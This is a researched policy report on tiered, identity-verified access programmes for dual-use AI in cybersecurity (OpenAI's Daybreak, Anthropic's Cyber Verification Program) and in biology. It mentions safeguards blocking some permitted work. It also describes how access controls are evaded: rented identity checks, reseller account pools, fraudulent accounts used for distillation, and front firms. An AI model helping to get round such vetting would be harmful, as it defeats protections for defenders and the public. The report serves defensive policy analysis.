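A selfie taken at home can't reach IAL3, however good the software is. Remote checks are also vulnerable to deepfakes and injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's. NIST added controls for both in the 2025 revision.

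Authentication has its own scale, the authenticator assurance levels (AALs). At the highest, AAL3, the user needs a cryptographic key that can't leave its device. A service can choose different levels on the two scales. Maler, a digital identity consultant, gives the example of light proofing at IAL1 with strong authentication at AAL3. That combination would suit a service where recognizing a returning user matters more than knowing their legal name. Access to dual-use capabilities needs both strong proofing and strong authentication, because investigators have to be able to find the person and the developer has to keep everyone else out of the account.

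NIST's scales don't cover the other two claims. The proofing volume applies only to human beings, so it has no level for a company, and Temoshok and colleagues exclude decisions about a person's suitability from its scope.

### What OpenAI checks

In Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity users, an individual customer first secures their account, then verifies their identity, then waits for a separate decision on access. Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses, handles the identity step. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this step includes a government ID, the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks perform, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

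An ID check links the account to someone investigators could find. Customer screening can catch a person on a sanctions list but would pass an attacker with a clean record. Device signals might reveal a compromised computer, but how much they contribute is hard to judge because OpenAI support staff can't give applicants details of the checks behind a result.

The hardware key protects the account after approval. When Brandt registers it, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, stores the private one and gives OpenAI the public one. At each login OpenAI sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI verifies the signature with the public key. The signature works only for OpenAI's real site, so a thief who lures Brandt to a fake login page gets nothing reusable. Many of these login credentials, called passkeys, sync between a user's phone and computer,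 but OpenAI requires a physical key whose credential nobody can copy. During registration the device also sends signed information about its model so OpenAI can confirm that it qualifies.

OpenAI introduced the requirement in stages. In April, it told individual members with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on stricter login rules from 1 June (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). Yubico (2026), which makes hardware keys, confirmed that the hardware requirement began on 1 September. OpenAI's help pages gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

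The stricter rules also stop attackers from getting around strong logins by persuading a support desk to reset an account, which is a common tactic. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that the setting disables password login and account recovery by email or text message. Someone who loses their keys must enter a saved recovery code and wait 48 hours, and support staff can't override this. An honest user who loses both the keys and the codes may lose the account permanently. If a member turns the setting off, OpenAI can withdraw the approval and require a new identity check.

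Under the April rules, organisations could take the easier option of attesting that their own staff login system resists phishing. OpenAI then relies on the organisation's word, much as NIH does when a university attests to its data security.

Identity checks do not establish a user's purpose, so OpenAI's reviewers also consider risk and intended use. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell access or extend it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the application form for organisations in Japan, asks for a professional use case and acknowledges that the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. Every tier also relies on the user being the person OpenAI approved.

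### Verified accounts for about a dollar

The clearest evidence that identity checks can fail comes from an investigation by the journalist Francis Cheng, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so resellers there recruit Indonesians to register accounts for strangers, buy a subscription and pass the identity check. One 24-year-old earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, using an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. She never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited about 20 others said each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah, of which she kept 20,000.

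Identity proofing can work as designed in such a case. The person is real, the document is genuine and the face matches. IAL3 would do no better, because its extra protections deal with forgery, theft and denial, whereas this document's owner is a willing participant. But proofing doesn't establish that the verified person is the one who later uses the account. If the buyer misused it, the records would lead investigators to someone who had earned a dollar and knew only what the brokers had told them in messages.

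The trade is organised and fairly cheap. Cheng cites the Indonesian publication Siberaman, which on 8 November counted 28 listings from 16 sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. Prices on one comparison site started at 65 yuan (about $10), and another shop charged $20. The market is older than its use for AI, and some of the brokers had previously arranged checks for cryptocurrency exchanges. Cheng notes that a Beijing investor paid about $90 for another person's identity documents in 2019, and that a 2024 advertisement offered Indonesians under $2 to verify an exchange account. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a buyer's price and the second is a worker's pay.

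Anthropic's controls did make access unreliable for buyers. Some jobs ended when the face check failed, and one seller warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after verification, with no refund. A Chinese developer estimated that he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. A researcher who paid about $190 for an account never managed to get into it. Unreliable access is a bigger problem for someone running a business on Claude than for an attacker who needs an account for one afternoon.

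### Resellers and fraudulent accounts

Other resellers' customers have no contact with the developer. In August 2026 Okta, which sells login software, described more than half a dozen services that pool accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. One claimed to charge 5–15% of the official price by exploiting the free credits that cloud companies give new customers. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. The Hacker News reported that a similar service had nearly 970 users.

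Those are small numbers, although Okta believes it saw only a fraction of the market. The cloud credits show that better checks at Anthropic alone wouldn't be enough. Customers can also reach Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, where Okta thinks the reseller had probably registered fraudulently. A developer that sells through other companies needs them to check customers as carefully as it does.

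Okta recommends requiring passkeys at sign-up and replacing permanent access keys for software with short-lived ones. It has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but this is weak evidence that passkeys prevent fraud if few of the services it tracks require them. Okta also has a commercial interest in the advice, and it concedes that a determined person could still open an account. Passkeys should help more against account theft, which Kirk (2026) describes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* as another source of resold access.

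The largest count of fraudulent accounts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which in February accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 of them to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each, and MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories of using thousands of such accounts to answer their own customers' prompts with Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

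Anthropic traced the February campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts, which someone checking one applicant at a time would miss. A limit on reusing documents would also help. When OpenAI introduced checks for organisations in 2025, it let each ID verify only one organisation in 90 days, according to Biometric Update. With a rule of one account per person, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 willing people. At the Indonesian rate for such jobs, one account would cost about $3 and the whole network about $60,000, which is a real expense for a discount reseller but not for a large AI company.

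These cases all involve ordinary accounts, so they don't show that anyone has rented access to a vetted tier. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model is a separate matter. A broker would find it much harder to recruit a security professional with a suitable employer and a reputation to lose than a student who needs money. But access to a stronger capability is worth more, so buyers could offer more for it. Anthropic also named security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up accounts among the routes that fraudsters exploited most, and it tightened verification for all three.

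### The arithmetic of errors

Even a check that works well will admit some attackers and refuse some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 0.5% of them are malicious. If the developer catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest applicants, it admits 5 attackers and turns away 199 honest people. These rates are invented, since no developer has published its own.

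| | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Honest | 9,950 | 9,751 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,756 | 244 |

The check admits five attackers and refuses 199 honest people. About four in five refusals are mistakes, even though the check accepts 98% of honest applicants, because honest applicants far outnumber attackers. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is dangerous. The assumption that the check stops 90% of attackers is also generous for an identity check alone, which would pass any attacker who used their own passport.

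Second attempts change the result considerably. If everyone refused could try once more, with the same chances each time:

```
attackers approved  =  50 × (1 − 0.10^0 × 0.90²)  =  9.5
honest refused      =  9,950 × 0.02²              =  about 4
```

An attacker with a 10% chance of passing each attempt is refused twice with probability 0.90², or 81%. A second attempt therefore nearly doubles the share of attackers who get in, from 10% to 19%, but leaves only about four honest applicants locked out. Real retries would help honest people less than this, because someone whose document the software can't read will probably fail again. An attacker can also learn from the first refusal.

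In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained of passing Persona's check and still being turned down. The user was told that the programme did not support retries or appeals at that time. OpenAI's instructions now allow another attempt if the system offers one, but support staff still can't overturn a decision.

Approved users can lose access by mistake too. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described losing access a day after being welcomed to the programme. OpenAI has acknowledged removing access from some individual accounts while fixing a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but did not guarantee they would be approved again.

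### Privacy and surveillance

Every applicant, including the 199 in the example, hands over an identity document and often an image of their face. In February 2026 researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's code exposed on a server authorised for US government use. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, the code could perform 269 distinct checks and compare faces with watchlists. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the discovery brought criticism of Discord, a chat platform that had used Persona.

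Persona replied that the exposed domain had never had federal customers and held no customer data. One of the researchers, who writes as celeste, published an exchange with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. She credited the company with a quick fix but objected that his first reply ignored a reference to an OpenAI watchlist database. The code is good evidence of what Persona's software can do, but it doesn't establish which of those checks OpenAI or any other customer runs.

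Anthropic, which also uses Persona, answers the privacy objection mainly by limiting who holds the data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Persona keeps the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, and Persona says it doesn't sell the data. Users have to trust these promises, and Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands, the case that worries people who fear government surveillance.

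A more thorough solution is to keep proof of a credential instead of the document. NIST's 2025 revision allows for digital wallets that users control, and HYPR, an identity software company, gives verifiable credentials and mobile driving licences as examples. A professional body could issue Brandt a digitally signed statement that he holds its certificate. The AI developer would check the signature and record the result and the date. It would never need a scan of his passport, so a breach would expose much less.

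The developer would also have less to give investigators, unless the issuer kept a record of Brandt's identity and agreed to disclose it after serious misuse. An accomplice could lend someone a wallet as easily as they could take a face check for them. Anthropic's users don't have this option for now, because the company accepts only physical documents, not digital or mobile IDs.

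## How do the current access programmes for cyber security work?

After an applicant passes an identity check, the developer must still decide which capabilities to unlock. OpenAI and Anthropic both use access tiers. OpenAI first opened its programme to individual security professionals, then added stricter tiers for stronger models. Anthropic first admitted a few dozen chosen organisations, and did not let individuals apply for its strongest models until October 2026.

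### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. Automated monitors checked for suspicious requests, and OpenAI expected them to interrupt some honest users. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing software or from someone planning to break into it. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, while teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defenders.

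On 14 April, OpenAI announced that it would expand its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It wanted to admit people by objective criteria and automate more of the decisions, because it didn't think it should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. In November, OpenAI said "thousands" of security professionals were taking part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That figure is too vague to show how far the expansion got.

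Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after OpenAI's suite of security products. At the end of November OpenAI described them as follows:

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Writing and reviewing secure code | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attacks on test targets, vulnerability research |
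| Who may apply | No application needed | Adults and organisations | Organisations, with a few existing exceptions |
| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra | Fewer refusals, including on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Red customers can get far more help than Blue customers with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in a test of such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removes filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The test covered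 only very sensitive requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for.

Blue customers also have to choose between GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, which applies the same safeguards to them as to everyone else, and a weaker model that refuses less.

In November, OpenAI added another check for GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, a step above its predecessor's "High". Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that only selected Red customers could use the model at first, though OpenAI planned to extend it to all of them. Approved access at any tier takes effect only once an administrator enables it. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then switch it on, so routine work stays under the standard safeguards.

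Some companies use these models under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to its permissive models because it can see less of how they use them. It had the same concern about customers who use its models through another company's platform. Approval still doesn't include zero data retention by default, and customers with zero retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

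### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this release to a small group with OpenAI's wider release a week later.

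The first partners had signed confidentiality agreements, which limited what others could learn from their findings. In May, Anthropic said the partners could share information about cyber threats with outsiders, according to *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* in Becker's Hospital Review. A member of Congress had asked Anthropic to reconsider the agreements. Anthropic said the partners had originally requested confidentiality.

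On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications services, or supplied software to organisations that did. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A programme that vetted partners in small batches was therefore unlikely to reach most defenders in time.

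Anthropic first gave customers the model's results rather than direct access to the model. From 21 August, business customers could use Claude Security to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. That is reasonable, although a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker if the code belongs to someone else. Anthropic intends the product only for code the customer owns.

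### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into this program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work. Every tier includes Mythos models, and Glasswing's members move to the highest tier.

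The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood at the start of December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
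| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| Evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Also proof of testing experience | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access can't do |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; software access keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
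| Data retention | Required by default | Required by default | Required by default |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. A water company that only wants to investigate intrusions belongs in Defense Access, while a team authorised to attack the control systems might need Specialized Access.

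Anthropic prohibits certain activities in every tier, including:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last rule will catch only careless attackers, since others can leave their intent out of the prompt.

The 30-day storage rule for Mythos models still applies by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations with an exemption can keep the exemption for internal work, but the promised customer-controlled storage wasn't yet generally available in early December. This delay mostly shuts out customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models. Bedrock can't yet support the human review of safety alerts that the programme normally requires, so only customers with an exemption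 can join through Bedrock.

Google takes part in Anthropic's programme as a Glasswing launch partner. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud, where customers can use all three tiers. It is unclear whether Google offers its own Gemini models through comparable tiers.

### Using the tools for outside customers

Anthropic's tiers cover an organisation's work on its own code, products and infrastructure. Security work for a customer needs a second approval, and each service or product needs its own application. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

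| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Results from a tool that the customer can't steer with prompts | Open for defensive work, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Any other access, such as a tool that accepts the customer's prompts | Not available |

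The applicant explains who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. An organisation that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. Anthropic has loosened this part of the programme once, since constrained products weren't open when it introduced the tiers in October.

OpenAI's ban on extending access to outsiders also covers customer-facing products. A separate partner programme lets approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare put OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

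### How a small testing firm would apply

Suppose Brandt, the security tester, works at a six-person firm that clients hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. If Brandt applied to Anthropic as an individual, he could get only Defense Access, so the firm has to apply. The firm's Claude Team plan is also limited to Defense Access. It therefore opens an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, and an administrator submits one application for the whole firm.

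The administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and shows a photo ID. Then the firm has to prove that it does penetration testing. Any one of four proofs in its own name would be enough to apply:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security response teams
- a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw
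- a recognised testing accreditation, such as CREST

Brandt's firm has none of these, so it uses Anthropic's alternative for smaller firms. This requires all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

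The firm is three years old and has a website. Brandt and a colleague hold the OSCP, a certificate in penetration testing, and a client agrees to be a reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a certificate issuer's public page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

A firm founded eight months ago would fail the alternative route however skilled its staff were, and so would a firm with only one certified tester. Either might fix this most quickly by finding and reporting a flaw in public software, since one recent CVE credit in the firm's name replaces the whole second list. A CVE credit is a sensible test of ability, but many testers work on clients' private systems and never earn public credit.

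Next, the firm attests that it meets the security requirements. Brandt's colleagues sometimes use their own laptops for tests, so the firm has to buy company devices. It also has to limit which outside systems those devices can contact and run background checks on its staff. Large companies probably do most of this already, but for a firm of six it could cost more than the AI subscription. The published process relies on the firm's word for these controls.

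If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it reviews the rest, but Brandt still can't use the tier on clients' systems. For client work, the firm needs approval for a managed service, which suits its business because the staff run the model and the client receives only a finished report. Anthropic's targets are two weeks for Red Team Access and one for the managed service, so the firm could start client work after about three weeks if Anthropic meets both. If Anthropic refuses the application, the firm can reapply after seven days.

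The firm's clients may matter too. Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*.

These requirements would stop a casual impostor. A patient attacker could still set up a company, wait a year and recruit two certified testers, or buy a small firm that already qualifies. Either route would cost far more than the dollar a broker pays an Indonesian student for an ordinary account, and would involve more people who could expose the scheme.

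OpenAI publishes less guidance on what Brandt's firm should prepare. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but its general guide to Daybreak doesn't specify which certificates or records would be enough for Red. The guide permits tests that the system's owner has explicitly authorised, but limits Daybreak to "approved internal use". A firm that tests only clients' networks would need to ask OpenAI how both rules apply to its work.

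### What the programmes have achieved

Between April and July, Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. So far, more than 33,000 of all these flaws have been rated high or critical in severity.

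The count is rough. It draws on 33 reports from partners that sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey covered few partners. But the partners that replied may have been the most active, and the survey doesn't show how many of the flaws they would have found with a model that was already public.

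Finding flaws improves security only if someone repairs them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches had been released by October. That is far below the number of serious flaws, although an exact repair rate can't be calculated because the reporting is inconsistent. In June, Anthropic had already identified checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.

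OpenAI's best-known results are weaker evidence about its access programme, because its own researchers produced them. They used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. The public evidence on approved customers' results is mostly testimonials. The security company SpecterOps, for example, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

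Anthropic blames the current delays in Red Team Access on the number of applicants. Neither company has published its average waiting time or the share of applicants it approves. Approved customers who want to use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days.

Approval doesn't end the interruptions either. Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, each with several stages, and five attempts at each:

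| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Many of the blocks under Defense Access were probably intentional, since that tier isn't meant for running attacks, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards still sometimes block permitted work in every tier. The Red Team Access result is more important for security, because the model completed 68% of the attempts, about the same as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, an impostor who obtained Red Team Access would meet no automatic block, so protection would depend on the original vetting and on Anthropic noticing the misuse afterwards.

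OpenAI's approved users have similar complaints. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in one exploit test, GPT-6 Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test, and researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

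No published study measures how much misuse the tiers prevent. The companies' tests compare what a model will do at each tier, but they don't include attackers trying to get approved. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need to know how many malicious applicants each company refused, how many approved users it later removed for abuse, and whether the applicants it refused carried out their attacks with other tools. The companies could supply the first two figures for the cases they detected. It would be much harder to learn what refused attackers did next, because they have no reason to disclose it.

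## How are access programmes for biology being designed?

Most access plans for biology concentrate on checking users, and one would restrict the data that models learn from, because AI services have trouble judging which biological designs to withhold. Biologists can read the sequence of a new protein or stretch of DNA, the order of its chemical building blocks, but they often have to make it in a laboratory to learn what it does. Testing a software exploit is quicker, since a security tester can run it on a spare computer.

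### Why biology needs a different approach

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes the weaknesses of the usual filters. Users can get around a list of forbidden keywords. A homology search compares a sequence with those of known pathogens, so it misses a harmful design that resembles none of them. Software that predicts a protein's function is not yet reliable enough to tell whether a new protein would be toxic.

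A digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, so DNA suppliers have a second chance to stop an attacker. But their screening also relies on known sequences, so a sufficiently new design could pass both checks.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want advanced capabilities. These companies can pay lawyers and reviewers. But most of the latest specialised biology models come from academic laboratories, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic. A professor with a few students may have nobody to check applicants. If a student sets up a checking system, there may be nobody to run it after that student graduates.

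### The NTI framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), prepared for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, offers guidance to developers of biological AI tools. These tools are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. The paper recommends managed access, in which only validated users can get the riskier tools.

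A developer first rates the tool. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, and the developer considers how far the tool could help with each. For software that predicts a pathogen's properties, for instance, one scenario is finding changes that would make the pathogen more harmful. Three other factors can raise the rating:

- The developer trained or tested the model with new experimental data.
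- The model can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature.
- The model works across many kinds of organism.

The rating and the form of access together determine who may use the tool:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
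| 2, low | A general model of sequences from many species, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

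Above the lowest level, the requirement is one step less strict for hosted models, because the host can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. Hosting can also widen access, since users don't need a powerful computer or the skill to install the model.

Suppose Haddad, the vaccine researcher, wants to download a level 4 model. The developer would confirm her email address and her link to her institute. It would then check her identity more closely, by video call or government ID, and look for publications or other signs that she belongs to the scientific community. Finally, it would ask for evidence of her project, such as grant documents, or contact a colleague who knows about it. If she used a hosted version instead, she could skip the project check.

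DNA suppliers often ask for a biosafety officer's signature on risky orders. Carter and Butchello ask for less because their framework covers software that doesn't supply physical material, but they suggest extra oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

The ratings are the least settled part of the framework. Biosecurity experts have no established method for assigning them, so two developers could rate similar tools differently. A rating can also go out of date, such as when someone downloads a level 2 model and trains it further on pathogen data. Carter and Butchello propose licences that restrict sharing at level 2 and forbid it at levels 3 and 4, but these depend on the recipient's honesty, as the licence for the nuclear code MCNP did.

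Six case studies informed the framework. In the one with the strictest access, a US national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population. Only the laboratory's staff run the model. Federal agencies ask them about a scenario, and the staff brief the agencies on the results. This gives outsiders very little opportunity for misuse, but computing capacity limits how many scenarios the staff can run, and few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists can't inspect.

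A small organisation in another case study expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly money on lawyers. Carter and Butchello therefore address many of their recommendations to funders, who could pay for cheap hosting, shared platforms that vet users for many developers, and standard licences. Carter and Butchello also ask developers to assess the risks before training a model, match access to the model's risk level, and share what they learn.

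Money may not be enough to get scientists to adopt managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* points out that universities promote researchers partly for publishing open code and model weights, and that most promotion committees wouldn't give comparable credit for a managed release. A young scientist who followed the NTI framework could do more work and get less recognition. Funders could partly correct this by making managed access a condition of grants for high-risk tools.

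### Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues base their proposal on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. A bank verifies each customer's identity, refuses people under sanctions and watches for suspicious transactions. It can question a payment without first proving that it is criminal. Similarly, the host of a biology model would decide whether to trust the user instead of relying on software to judge whether each design is dangerous.

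The proposal has three tiers, which work together as layers of protection and are not levels of permission:

1. **Institutional gatekeeping.** The researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms who the researcher is, approves the purpose and checks government exclusion lists. The host decides which institutions to trust, with stricter standards for riskier models.
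2. **Output screening.** Software compares the model's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host can hold a suspicious result while a person reviews it.
3. **Behavioural monitoring.** The host looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated suspicious results or work that doesn't fit the stated project. A person decides whether to suspend access.

For example, a scientist developing a flu vaccine might generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software would flag them, but a reviewer would see that they fit the project. The same sequences would raise more concern if the user had described a project on mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

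The second tier uses the same homology searches that Feldman and colleagues criticise. They justify this by treating a match as a reason for review rather than proof of danger. This reduces the harm from false alarms but doesn't help when the search misses a harmful design. The third tier might still catch the user who made the design through their unusual behaviour. If it doesn't, protection depends on whether the institution vouched for someone trustworthy.

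An institution has some reason to be lenient when vouching for its staff, because it benefits from their research. Feldman and colleagues would therefore let hosts cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouches for people who break the rules. Hosts would also share a list of banned users and institutions, so that those banned from one service could not simply move to another. The list would make punishment more effective, but a mistake would shut an innocent researcher out of every service that uses it, and the proposal leaves appeals to each host.

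Feldman and colleagues cite the US select agent rules as a precedent for relying on institutions, but those rules are stricter because the government also approves each person after an FBI check. They include a similar federal check as an option for the riskiest AI models, and acknowledge that it would be the hardest part of their proposal to set up.

Nobody has tried the full scheme. Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts could start immediately by changing their terms of service, but the hosts would still have to choose trusted institutions and hire reviewers. They also acknowledge that the scheme, like other access controls, can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and that a front institution or a patient insider could defeat it.

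RAND (2026), a research organisation, similarly concluded that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group can find ways around the barriers. It therefore recommends managed access as one of nine measures, which include wider screening of DNA customers and faster responses to outbreaks.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The third proposal would restrict access to datasets before anyone has built a model. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues published a plan in *Science* for five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered BDL-0 to BDL-4 and modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A dataset's level depends on how much it could help an AI model gain worrying capabilities. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

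The strictest controls would cover a small amount of new virology data. The main concern in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* is data that connects changes in a pathogen's genes to changes in how it behaves, such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Such data could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, whereas a list of virus genomes only shows it what exists in nature.

Results from two existing models suggest that withholding training data works. ESM3, a protein model, performed much worse on virus-related tasks when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, showed a similar weakness when trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

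The weakness may not be permanent. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the plan, warned that some developers already leave out virology data voluntarily, but outsiders can add it back through further training if the data is public. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access, but said "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

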